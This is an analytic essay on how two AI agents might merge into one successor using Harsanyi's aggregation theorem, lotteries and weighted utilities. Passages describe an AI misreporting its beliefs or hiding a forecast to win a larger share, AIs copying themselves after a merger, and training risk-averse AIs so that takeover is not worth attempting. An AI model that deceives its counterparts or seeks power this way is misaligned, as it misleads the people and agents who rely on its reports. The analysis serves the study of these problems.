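But a party with better information has a reason to keep it secret. Suppose the paperclip AI's 90% estimate comes from a weather forecast that the staple AI has not seen. If the paperclip AI shares the forecast, both AIs believe 90%, there is no bet, and an even split gives each of them 0.71. If it keeps the forecast secret, it expects 0.81. The staple AI expects 0.73 from the bet, but if the forecast is right, it should expect only about 0.54.

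Critch and Russell suggest future work on how parties might share information in exchange for a change in the weights, and such a trade could work here. If the paperclip AI reveals the forecast in exchange for a fixed weight of 0.58, it receives about 66% of the universe, which is worth 0.81 to it, so it loses nothing by revealing the forecast. The staple AI gets 0.59 instead of 0.54. However, the staple AI still values the bet at 0.73, so it will agree only if it already suspects that its rival knows more. It also can't judge the forecast's value before hearing it.

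The parties may also lie about their beliefs. One reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* thought the rule discourages cheating, since a party gains by supplying a model that predicts well. Another pointed out that parties may be unwilling or unable to describe their beliefs precisely enough. The second concern is more serious, because a party that knows the other's beliefs can sometimes gain by misreporting its own. Suppose both AIs have linear returns and equal weights, and the paperclip AI thinks rain is 60% likely while the staple AI thinks it is 80% likely. If both are honest, the staple AI gets the universe if it rains and the paperclip AI gets it if it stays dry, which the paperclip AI thinks is 40% likely. If the paperclip AI claims to be 90% sure of rain, it gets the universe if it rains instead, which it actually thinks is 60% likely.

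A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* doubted that any of this matters for a very capable AI, which could estimate probabilities better than anyone else and so should do what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as it did. This works if the successor can find out the truth before it has to act. An AI that is 90% sure of its combination is also 90% sure that a successor who examines the lock will agree with it, so it has little reason to fear that successor. The reply was that the answer probably depends on what priors are and whether people share them. If they don't, each party may regard a successor with other priors as mistaken, however much evidence it has.

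Which successor is better therefore depends on who has to accept it. Two AIs that can refuse to merge will judge each proposal by their own beliefs. If they still disagree after sharing their evidence, they have no reason to accept an average that both consider wrong, and a successor that follows Critch's formula can offer both more. The case for averaging is stronger when someone builds an AI on behalf of people who never negotiated. Many of their disagreements will come from ordinary mistakes, and few of them would later approve of an AI that had bet their interests on those mistakes.

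## What remains when the assumptions hold only in part

A merger can fail to fit Harsanyi's theorem if the parties have different beliefs. It can also fail to fit if the successor occasionally goes against the parties' shared preferences, if a party violates an axiom of expected utility, or if the parties or their goals change after the agreement. In most of these cases something like the weighted sum survives, though it is sometimes too vague to determine what the successor should do.

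### A successor that nearly respects unanimity

Designers who aim for a weighted sum will probably miss it by a little, so the successor will sometimes choose an option that every party considers slightly worse. Nascimento (2026) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that such a successor's utility function is still close to a weighted sum. He loosens the Pareto condition by a tolerance ε, so that when every party finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, the successor may value A below B by at most ε.

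He measures the distance between two utility functions by the largest gap between them over all lotteries. A successor meets the looser condition if and only if its utility function is within ε/2 of a constant plus some weighted sum with non-negative weights. With finitely many outcomes, the distance to the nearest such function is half of the successor's worst violation.

Take the successor that values the mixed universe at 0.9, although both AIs value it at 0.7. Its worst violation is the one that illustrated Mennen's proof, where it values one gamble about 0.143 higher than another while both AIs are indifferent. So ε is about 0.143, and some weighted sum lies within 0.071 of the successor's utility function. That sum gives each AI a weight of about 0.643 and subtracts 0.071:

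| Outcome | Successor's utility | Nearest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| All paperclips, or all staples | 0.5 | 0.571 |
| Mixed universe | 0.9 | 0.829 |
| Ruin | 0 | −0.071 |

This also limits what the parties can lose. When the successor chooses B although both AIs prefer A, the weighted sum falls by at most ε. If the two AIs lose equally, each can lose at most 0.143 / (2 × 0.643), or about 0.11. The successor can come very close to that limit by turning down the coin flip for a gamble with slightly more than a 5/9 chance of the mixed universe. For the successor that values the mixed universe at 0.69, the limit is about 0.007. These limits help answer a reader of Mennen's post, who wanted to know how bad the results of another design would be.

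The limit protects each party only in proportion to its weight. If the paperclip AI has a weight of 0.99, the staple AI has a weight of 0.01, and the tolerance is 0.01, the staple AI could lose everything in a choice that makes no difference to the paperclip AI. A looser version of strong Pareto doesn't help, because a successor that completely ignores the staple AI still satisfies it for every positive tolerance.

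The theorem is also informative only if the tolerance is small compared with the range of the successor's utilities. In one of Nascimento's examples, two parties with exactly opposite goals are both indifferent between the second and third of three outcomes. The successor values the first outcome at 0 and the third at 1. If it values the second at 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 is enough, and the theorem is informative. If it values the second at 0, the tolerance has to be 1, the whole range, and the theorem gives no information.

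A variant may suit a merger better because each party sets a threshold on its own scale. The successor has to follow the parties only when every party prefers A to B by at least its threshold. With a finite number of outcomes, the successor's utility function is then a weighted sum plus an error that varies by no more than the weighted sum of the thresholds. With weights of one half and thresholds of 0.02, the error varies by at most 0.02.

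Near agreement also weakens the impossibility result about beliefs, but only if the parties want nearly the same things. If their utilities for outcomes never differ by more than ε/2, a successor that averages their beliefs and adopts one party's goals has an expected utility within ε/2 of a weighted sum of theirs. This could apply to two versions of the same AI, but not to the paperclip AI and the staple AI.

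### Parties that cannot compare some options

Suppose neither AI can decide how good the mixed universe is, and each considers every value from 0.4 to 0.7 reasonable. Each prefers the mixed universe to a 30% chance of its favourite universe, and prefers an 80% chance to the mixed universe, but neither can rank the mixed universe against a 50% chance, which violates completeness.

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, describe an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions. The agent finds A at least as good as B only if every function in the set gives A at least as much utility as B. A set of utility functions can also describe a party that knows exactly what it wants but whose goals the other side can only estimate. This is likely if the parties are neural networks that nobody can fully interpret.

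Their theorem allows the successor to have a set of utility functions too. If it finds A at least as good as B whenever all the parties do, then each function in its set is a weighted sum of one function from each party's set. The result requires a technical condition, which holds, for example, if finitely many functions are enough to describe each party.

The weights may differ from one function to the next, so the successor can be more decisive than the parties or less so. With equal weights, it could value the mixed universe at exactly 0.6 and rank everything, although neither AI can. But suppose both AIs value the mixed universe at exactly 0.7 and have not agreed on weights, and the successor uses every weight for the paperclip AI from 0.2 to 0.8. Under all these weights, it values the mixed universe at 0.7 and a fair coin flip between the pure outcomes at 0.5, so it prefers the mixed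 universe. It can't rank the mixed universe against all paperclips, which it values at anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

Weights and utility functions can also depend on each other. A successor might give the paperclip AI a weight of 3/4 only under one interpretation of the staple AI's goals, and a weight of 1/4 only under another. An agreement that listed the acceptable weights and interpretations separately could not describe this dependence.

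Pareto indifference is much weaker here than in Harsanyi's theorem, because it applies only when every party is exactly indifferent, and an undecided party seldom is. Danan and colleagues show that it lets the successor add one of a party's utility functions and subtract another of that party's functions.

Their theorem also lets the successor ignore the parties' doubts. If both AIs consider every value from 0.4 to 0.7 reasonable, a successor that uses only 0.4 satisfies the condition and will never make the mixed universe. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, prevent this by requiring that if no party finds A at least as good as B, the successor doesn't either. This requirement applies, for instance, when some parties prefer B and the others can't decide.

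The mixed universe might be worth 0.7, more than the coin flip, or only 0.4, less than the coin flip, so neither AI finds either option at least as good as the other. Under the new requirement, the successor must also remain undecided between them. In the table, a "combination" is one utility function from each party's set. The last two results assume that there is a pair of outcomes that all these functions rank in the same order, as they do with the mixed universe and ruin.

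| What the successor must do | What this implies about its utility functions |
|---|---|
| Find A at least as good as B if every party does | Each is a weighted sum of some combination |
| Not find A at least as good as B if no party does | Every combination has a weighted sum among them |
| Not find B at least as good as A if every party prefers A | At least one is a weighted sum of at least one combination |

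If the successor satisfies the first two conditions and all the parties share the same set of utility functions, it must have that set too. This seems right for an AI that serves people who never negotiated, because nobody has authorized it to settle their doubts.

Two AIs that merge by agreement have a reason to settle their doubts beforehand, because the successor will have to act even when it can't compare its options. Suppose it plans to make the mixed universe and is offered the coin flip instead. It has no preference, so it may accept. It may then trade the coin flip for a plan to make the mixed universe with a 1% risk of ruin, since it can't compare those two either. Both AIs consider this last plan worse than the original. The successor could avoid such trades by remembering what it has given up, but the parties would have to build in that rule. They could instead agree on a single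 value of the mixed universe for each AI. They would then have to bargain over these values too, because with equal weights the successor makes the mixed universe only if the average of the two values is at least 0.5.

### Parties and successors that do not maximize expected utility

An agent violates continuity if it values one goal infinitely more than another. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, drop continuity and completeness and keep only independence. With suitable Pareto conditions, the successor's utility is still a sum of the parties' utilities, but these utilities can be tables of numbers instead of single numbers. In each row of a table, an earlier entry matters infinitely more than a later one.

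Suppose the paperclip AI wants above all to avoid ruin and uses paperclips only to break ties, while the staple AI has ordinary preferences. A successor that can compare all options then has to decide how important staples are:

- If it trades staples against the risk of ruin at some finite rate, staples are infinitely more important to it than paperclips.
- If it trades staples against paperclips at some finite rate, it will not accept the slightest additional risk of ruin for any number of staples.

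It can't do both. Two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk of ruin, so a successor of the second kind would spend nearly all its effort on reducing that risk, and paperclips and staples would barely affect its choices. The staple AI would do well to insist that the paperclip AI replace its infinite priority with a very large finite one.

Dai and Garrabrant would have the merged agent give up the independence axiom. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), the economist Yves Sprumont dropped expected utility for the group's preferences in 2013 and arrived at the relative egalitarian rule. This rule scales each party's utility from 0 to 1 and ranks lotteries by how well the worst-off party does. If each AI values the mixed universe at 0.4, the coin flip scores 0.5, the mixed universe 0.4, and each pure outcome 0. A successor that follows the rule prefers the coin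 flip to either of its possible results, as Dai's example requires. Its best policy is efficient, so by the supporting-line argument it also maximizes some weighted sum of the AIs' utilities.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, let the parties depart from expected utility as well. They start from a single ranking of prospects, where a prospect is what a lottery offers to one party, and they use it for all parties. This ranking has to be transitive, but it need not satisfy completeness, continuity or independence. They then make three assumptions about the successor:

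- It cares only about which prospect each party faces.
- When all parties face the same prospect, it agrees with the ranking.
- Swapping the parties' places makes no difference to it, even if the swap happens in only one branch of a larger lottery.

Exactly one successor satisfies all three. To evaluate a lottery, it averages the parties' prospects, as though it were choosing for one party picked at random, and then applies the ranking to this average.

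Even this successor is indifferent between the coin flip and making only paperclips. Making only paperclips gives one AI certain success and the other certain failure, which averages to a 50% chance of success. The coin flip gives each AI a 50% chance, so the average is the same. To have the preference that Dai and Garrabrant want, their successor must therefore reject the third assumption as well as independence.

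If the parties are cautious, the successor can still choose differently from one that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose each AI values a prospect at 0.4q² + 0.6p², where p is its chance of full success and q its chance of at least partial success. The mixed universe counts as partial success for both and is worth 0.4 to each, while a 50% chance of full success, with failure otherwise, is worth 0.25. The successor therefore makes the mixed universe. If the AIs instead maximized expected utility and valued the mixed universe at 0.4, a successor that weighted them equally would reject it.

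But this successor can go against the parties' preferences. Suppose the staple AI's full success is already secure, and the successor must choose between certain partial success for the paperclip AI and a 62% chance of full success. The paperclip AI prefers the certain option, by 0.4 to 0.384, and the staple AI is indifferent. With the certain option, the average prospect is an even chance of full or partial success, worth 0.55. With the gamble, it is an 81% chance of full success, worth 0.656, so the successor gambles. McCarthy and colleagues show that, in their framework, the successor respects unanimity essentially if and only if the shared ranking satisfies independence.

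The result also requires more agreement than Harsanyi's theorem does. Somebody has to decide that full success for the paperclip AI counts the same as full success for the staple AI, and their separate preferences don't determine whether it does.

### Whether advanced AIs would satisfy the axioms

Some writers expect advanced AIs to satisfy the axioms because an agent that violates them can lose money. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and will end up with A again and less money. These writers argue that developers will work hard to make AIs competent, that competent agents don't let others exploit them in this way, and that an agent nobody can exploit must satisfy all four axioms. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects this argument for two reasons.

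Nobody has shown that an agent that violates continuity can be forced into a guaranteed loss. An AI that puts avoiding ruin infinitely above everything else will pay a penny to remove any risk of ruin, however small. It gets something it values each time, though the trade may look foolish. Philosophers have argued that agents that violate any of the other three axioms can be exploited, but Elliott Thornley disputes the argument for completeness.

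Second, Bales thinks that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh its benefits. An agent's inconsistent preferences are harmless unless someone knows about them and can offer the right trades, and an opponent can use fraud or force against an expected-utility maximizer too. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even if each director's preferences are consistent. If Alice ranks X over Y over Z, Bob ranks Y over Z over X, and Carol ranks Z over X over Y, a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Yet companies with such boards survive in competitive markets.

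Immunity also takes up computing power and development effort that could go into other abilities. It has another drawback when an AI builds a successor. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. Suppose the successor prefers A to C. It will then give up resources to get A instead of C, which is a worse outcome by the original AI's preferences.

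A party with cyclic preferences has no utility function to include in the weighted sum, so the parties have to break the cycle before they can apply the theorem. Wherever they break it, that party loses something by its own standards, and each party may want to break the other's cycle at the point that suits itself.

The best reply is the weaker claim, which Bales accepts, that the threat of exploitation will push AIs closer to expected-utility maximization, especially in situations that they often meet or where somebody is likely to exploit them. Exploitation is likely in a merger because each party stands to gain a share of everything the other controls and inspects the other's code, which Bales suggests could make exploitation easier. The parties also choose the successor's preferences, so they can make those preferences consistent even if their own are not.

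Bales also points out that any behaviour fits some choice of probabilities and utilities, so the claim that an AI maximizes expected utility predicts nothing on its own. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this problem because it fixes the lotteries in advance and ties the successor's utilities to those of the parties.

If the successor only approximately maximizes expected utility, Nascimento's bound doesn't apply, because he relaxes only the Pareto condition. The 2020 paper by McCarthy and colleagues gives a partial substitute. If the shared ranking behaves like expected utility for small changes to a prospect, the successor behaves like a maximizer of total utility for small changes to a lottery, though the utilities it adds up may change as the lottery does. This gives little guidance for a choice between two very different futures.

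### Parties whose goals change

Harsanyi's theorem applies to one fixed list of utility functions. If the original AIs hand over everything and shut down, as Dai proposed, their goals can't change afterwards, and the successor serves the goals they had when they merged. But Critch's two nations and the couple with the robot would continue to exist, so their goals could still change.

A successor that always serves a party's current goals can end up serving none of them well. Suppose a party wants paperclips now but will want thumbtacks when the work is half done, so the successor builds paperclip factories and later scraps them. Suppose also that a finished plan is worth 1 to the version of the party that wants it and 0 to the other, while switching plans midway is worth 0.3 to each. Flipping a coin at the start and following one plan to the end would give each version an expected value of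 0.5, so both would prefer the coin flip to a successor that switched plans.

We can apply the theorem by counting the earlier and later versions of a party as two parties. The successor must then give each version a fixed weight from the start. The earlier version has no reason to agree to this unless it cares what its later self wants or the later version will be able to withdraw. A nation that keeps its army has a strong reason to give its future governments some weight, since they could otherwise break the agreement.

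Economists also treat successive generations as separate individuals, and the 2019 theorem by McCarthy and colleagues allows infinitely many of them. Infinitely many generations cannot all have the same ordinary positive weight, because the weights would have no finite total. Either the weights shrink for later generations, or each weight is infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. In one of their examples, a successor with infinitesimal weights satisfies all the Pareto conditions but violates continuity. It gives more weight to a tiny change in the average over the whole series than to any benefit, however large, to a finite number of generations.

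If parties can be added or removed, the theorem also requires a way for the successor to compare existing with not existing. The 2020 paper extends the random-party rule to this case. If the shared ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility, the successor maximizes expected total utility, and every additional party that is better off existing adds to that total. AIs would then still have an incentive to copy themselves after the merger, unless the agreement excluded parties created later.

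## How often a merger would need a lottery

Whether two AIs need a lottery depends on the shape of their frontier. Where it curves outward, a successor with suitable weights is enough. Where it is flat, or where it curves inward without randomness, as in Dai's 60% example, they may need a lottery. Writers on merged AIs disagree about which shape would be common, mainly because they disagree about what kinds of goals AIs will have.

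### Goals that saturate and goals that don't

One participant in the discussion of Ngo's 2025 post accepted that the parties need a coin flip if they aim for a point on a flat part of the frontier. But this participant expected realistic agents to want more complicated things than as much cake as possible, so the frontier would usually be curved and the parties could merge without a lottery. An AI with many separate wants has diminishing returns to resources, even if it cares about all its wants equally, because it can first satisfy the ones that need the least. Suppose it has ten projects, each worth 0.1 to it, and the smallest needs 1/55 of the universe, the next 2/55, and so on up to 10/55. With half of the universe it can finish the six smallest, so an even split is worth 0.6 to it instead of 0.5.

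Another participant put most weight on goals with linear returns. On this view, goals that don't grow with scale need so few of a very large universe's resources that nobody has to bargain over them. That leaves bargaining over goals that can always use more. If two such goals have weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the successor gives everything to one side. This participant was describing personal values, not predicting those of AIs, but a desire for paperclips has the same form if each additional star yields as many paperclips as the last.

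Both views could be right about the same pair of AIs. Suppose each AI gets a utility of 0.5 from having at least 1% of the universe, plus 0.5 times its share. If the weights are 0.51 for the paperclip AI and 0.49 for the staple AI, the successor gives the staple AI 1% of the universe and the paperclip AI the other 99%. The paperclip AI gets nearly everything, with a utility of 0.995, but the staple AI still has a utility of 0.505, about half of its maximum.

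The frontier also curves if only one of the AIs has diminishing returns. In another forum discussion, somebody argued that nearly all the value systems that compete with utilitarianism are at least partly insensitive to scale, so a small fraction of the available resources would mostly satisfy them. Someone replied that a party with such values would probably still demand half the resources if it had half the power. However, the two parties could then trade, so that the one that cares less about scale gets more security and the other gets more expected resources.

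For example, suppose the accessible universe is equally likely to contain 1 or 3 units of resources. The paperclip AI's utility is linear in the resources it gets, and the staple AI's is the square root of what it gets. If the staple AI gets a quarter of the resources, its expected utility is about 0.68. If it instead gets 0.5 units in both cases, its expected utility rises to about 0.71, and the paperclip AI still expects 1.5 units. A successor with weights of about 0.41 on the paperclip AI's utility and 0.59 on the staple AI's makes this trade without special instruction.

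### Training AIs to have diminishing returns

Developers may be able to influence how much an AI wants additional resources. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend that they try. The two philosophers worry about an AI that ends up wanting paperclips, with linear returns, against its developers' intentions. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, nobody can buy its cooperation for less than half the universe. So they propose training AIs towards a utility function of the form

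u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures how cautious it is. With α = 0.01, the AI prefers a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of everything. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment is about $3.94 million, which is still affordable.

Two AIs like this would have little reason to fight over the weights, and their merger wouldn't need a lottery. Suppose α = 0.01 for both and their successor has a trillion dollars to divide. The weighted sum is largest when the paperclip AI gets half of the money plus ln(w₁/w₂)/(2α). Even weights of 0.99 and 0.01 therefore shift the division by only about $230 from an even split, whereas between linear AIs, an AI with a weight of 0.51 would get all the money. A merger also needs no lottery if only the staple AI is cautious and the paperclip AI is linear. With equal weights and both utilities scaled from 0 to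 1, the successor gives the staple AI about $2,300, which puts it within one ten-billionth of its maximum utility, and gives the paperclip AI the rest.

This proposal is about how to train AIs and doesn't predict what they will want by default. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that the training would change an AI's ultimate goals as well as its behaviour. If resources turn into paperclips at a constant rate, an AI that is cautious about resources either doesn't value paperclips linearly, is irrational, or is mistaken about what resources can do. Irrationality or serious mistakes would make it perform badly in the rest of its training, so they expect its goals to change instead. They report early experiments in which language models learned caution at low stakes and kept much, but not all, of it when the stakes were astronomically high. But nobody can safely test an AI on a real chance to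 take over the world. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Risk Averse AIs*, one reader said it would be surprising if anything like current techniques made this caution carry over to a superintelligence. The author who replied was also unsure, and claimed only that the chances were high enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

An AI might also reason its way out of its caution. With many kinds of diminishing returns, an AI that rejects a single gamble may accept a long series of them, because the results average out. Many copies of the AI could reason this way about their combined gambles, and would then act almost as if their returns were linear. The formula above avoids this, because an agent that follows it and rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects them as a package.

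We might not learn much about mergers even from successful training. An AI that is content with a few hundred dollars has little reason to acquire half a universe, so the AIs that negotiate over a universe may mostly be those whose goals stayed close to linear.

### Letting the costs decide

Linear goals don't have to lead to a lottery, because an uncertain fact about the world can replace the coin. Suppose the two AIs merge without knowing which kind of item will take fewer resources to make. One kind will yield 1.2 items per unit of resources and the other 0.8, and each kind is equally likely to have the higher yield. The successor has one unit of resources.

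An even split of the resources gives each AI half a unit at an average yield of 1, for an expected value of 0.5. A successor with equal weights gives everything to the goal with the higher yield, so each AI has an even chance of getting 1.2, for an expected value of 0.6. A coin flip for the whole universe would give each AI an expected value of 0.5, since the coin might land on the goal with the lower yield.

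The weights don't have to be exact under this arrangement. If w is the paperclip AI's weight, the successor makes paperclips when they are easier to make if 1.2w is more than 0.8(1 − w), and it makes staples when they are easier to make if 1.2(1 − w) is more than 0.8w. Both conditions hold for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. If the yields were 1.01 and 0.99, the range would shrink to between 0.495 and 0.505. The parties can therefore set the weights less precisely when they know less about the yields in advance.

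With a wider range of possible yields, the frontier becomes curved even though both AIs are linear. Suppose a unit of resources makes either x paperclips or 2 − x staples, where x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. With equal weights, each AI has an even chance of getting everything and an expected yield of 0.625. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the paperclip AI gets everything in 60% of cases, and the expected yields are 0.72 paperclips and 0.52 staples. The parties can therefore adjust their expected yields gradually by changing the weights, even though one AI gets everything in each case. So linear goals alone do not imply that a deterministic merger will fail.

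The same method works for Dai's 60% example if the AIs merge before they know which goal will have a 91% chance of success and which a 90% chance. A successor with equal weights then gives each of them 0.455, slightly more than the 0.4525 they would expect from a coin flip.

Uncertainty about the costs can replace a coin toss only until the parties learn the costs. They also need to hand over their resources before then, for the same reason they should before a coin toss.

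### Many separate decisions

The need for a lottery also depends on the number of separate decisions. Suppose two AIs are dividing a universe of indivisible regions, and each AI's utility is the number of regions it gets. If there is only one region, one AI gets nothing, and only a lottery can give both a chance. If there are ten, each gets five. If there are eleven, one AI gets six and the other five, and they can either accept that gap or toss a coin for the eleventh region. With a million and one regions, the gap is still one region, which hardly matters.

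When regions differ in value, the AIs can do better than an even split. Suppose there are five:

| Region | Worth to the paperclip AI | Worth to the staple AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

A successor with equal weights gives regions 1 and 2 to the paperclip AI and regions 4 and 5 to the staple AI, so each has 9. Only region 3 is tied. If they toss a coin for it, each expects 10.5, whereas one coin toss for all five regions would give each an expected 7.5 and leave one of them with nothing.

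The general reason is the Shapley–Folkman theorem. Suppose someone uses a lottery in each of many separate choices, and the choices contribute to the totals of one or more quantities. The theorem implies that they could reach the same expected totals by using lotteries in no more choices than there are quantities and picking a definite option in the rest. In a merger, the quantities are the parties' utilities, so two AIs need lotteries in at most two decisions, however many they face.

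The argument that limits the number of outcomes in a lottery also limits the number of regions that need a coin. If the successor uses a separate coin for each of three regions, it can shift the three probabilities, without changing either AI's expected utility, until one region no longer needs a coin. If the result is efficient, one coin is enough, just as an efficient lottery needs one fewer outcome.

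Luo and Pappas found a similar pattern for their machine, which has several average costs to keep low. The corners of its feasible set correspond to policies without randomness. To reach a point on the edge between two neighbouring corners, the machine needs to randomize in at most one of the situations it can be in. With K costs, some points elsewhere on the frontier may require it to randomize in up to K situations. The machine meets these situations repeatedly and only the long-run averages count, so the random choices even out and no party risks losing everything on one draw.

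The theorem doesn't help when a goal depends on the total reaching a threshold. Suppose again that there are ten regions, but each AI gets a utility of 1 if it has at least six of them and 0 otherwise. No division satisfies both AIs, and the same is true with more regions if each AI still needs a majority. The theorem assumes that each party's utility is the sum of what it gets from separate decisions. Here each AI's utility depends only on its total, so dividing the regions is a single decision, however many there are.

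Tossing a separate coin for each region is even worse for such goals than a fixed winner. If the successor does this with the ten regions, each AI has only a 38% chance of getting six or more, and there is about a 25% chance that they get five each and both fail. If there were a thousand regions and each AI needed 600, both would almost certainly fail. A single toss for all the regions gives each AI a 50% chance.

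If the threshold applies to each region separately, the merger doesn't need a single large lottery. An AI that wants as many regions as possible to be at least 60% paperclips can have five of the ten, and a staple AI with the same kind of goal can have the other five. How often mergers would need such a lottery therefore depends on how many AIs have goals that require more than half of the universe, such as one very large project.

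### Learning agents with several objectives

Researchers have run into dented frontiers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and gets several separate scores instead of one. A standard test is Deep Sea Treasure, which Peter Vamplew and colleagues devised. A submarine moves through a grid one cell at a time and ends its trip when it reaches one of ten treasures. One score is the treasure's value. The other falls by 1 with every move. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the values in the original task and in a later version without a dent. For the shortest route to each treasure, they are:

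| Moves | Original value | Value in the version without a dent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 15.1 |
| 9 | 16 | 16.1 |
| 13 | 24 | 19.6 |
| 14 | 50 | 20.3 |
| 17 | 74 | 22.4 |
| 19 | 124 | 23.7 |

All ten trips are efficient, because a more valuable treasure always takes longer to reach. In the version without a dent, each trip is also optimal for some weights. In the original, only the trips to the nearest and farthest treasures are. The submarine should go for the 124 if treasure has a weight above about 0.13, and for the 1 if the weight is lower. The other eight treasures lie below the straight line between these two. For example, the trip of 14 moves brings back 50, but the line is at about 90 there. According to *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022), Vamplew and colleagues pointed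 out in 2008 that a method that relies only on weighted sums cannot find the policies in the dent.

Choosing at random makes up for the loss. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2009), in *Constructing stochastic mixture policies for episodic multiobjective reinforcement learning tasks*, studied agents that choose among several fixed policies at random. If the submarine goes to the farthest treasure with probability 13/18 and to the nearest otherwise, it makes 14 moves on average and collects about 90, while the fixed 14-move trip collects 50. A coin flip helps the paperclip AI and the staple AI in the same way when the mixed universe is worth only 0.4 to each.

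The submarine can get the same averages without randomness by taking 13 of every 18 trips to the farthest treasure and the other five to the nearest. Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017) tested two algorithms for learning policies that change over time in *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*. Both performed substantially better than fixed, non-random policies. A merged AI could similarly alternate between its parties' goals, as long as the turns are short and finishing one project doesn't depend on abandoning another. It would have to remember what it had already done. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a condition under which policies that react only to the current situation can reach every efficient point that policies with memory can.

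Averages are the wrong measure if every trip matters. Some experiments with Deep Sea Treasure set a limit of 16 moves. If this applies to each trip, the treasure worth 50 always meets the limit, while the mixture exceeds it 13 times out of 18, because the farthest treasure takes 19 moves. Weights can select the treasure worth 50 if the axes show utilities instead of moves. If time utility is 1 for a trip within the limit and 0 for any other, and treasure utility is proportional to value, with the 124 scoring 1, the treasure worth 50 is optimal for any treasure weight up to about 0.63. Some of the dents in these experiments may therefore come from the choice of scores. In a merger, the axes are already the parties' utilities, so a dent there does not come from that choice.

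More recent experiments confirm that weights are hard to use when nobody knows the frontier's shape. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained agents on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with a dented frontier. They compared weighted sums, using 11 settings of the weights and 400,000 steps for each, with Pareto Q-learning, which tracks many efficient policies at once and needs no weights. Averaged over ten runs, both methods reached similar scores on the usual measure, the area of the graph that the discovered policies dominate, but Pareto Q-learning got there much faster.

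A method can score well on that measure while missing eight of the ten policies, because with the original treasure values and no discounting of later rewards, the two extreme treasures alone cover about 91% of the area that all ten cover. Shah and Jeewa also found that the methods with weights often lost good policies discovered during training.

Researchers have also tried replacing the weighted sum with other formulas. Shah and Jeewa also tested one of these, the Chebyshev rule, which picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that a smoothed version of this rule handles dents better than weighted sums do, but still has trouble when the frontier also has gaps. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how several other formulas, which in theory should reach into dents, went wrong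 in training. It traces one failure to a training signal that pushed the agent towards situations with high predicted rewards, whether or not its own actions had led there.

None of this measures how common dents would be among the goals of real AIs, because the designers of these tasks chose the frontiers. In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021), Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues proved that the original task is quite simple and not always representative of practical problems.

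The other formulas would also be of limited use in a merger. Suppose the mixed universe is worth 0.4 to each AI. It falls short of the ideal point (1, 1) by 0.6 for both AIs, while each pure outcome falls short by 1 for one of them. A successor that follows the Chebyshev rule with equal weights and cannot randomize would therefore make the mixed universe. Both AIs would prefer a coin flip between the pure outcomes, which has an expected shortfall of only 0.5 for each. The rule helps a successor that cannot randomize, but AIs that can arrange one trustworthy random draw do better with a lottery.
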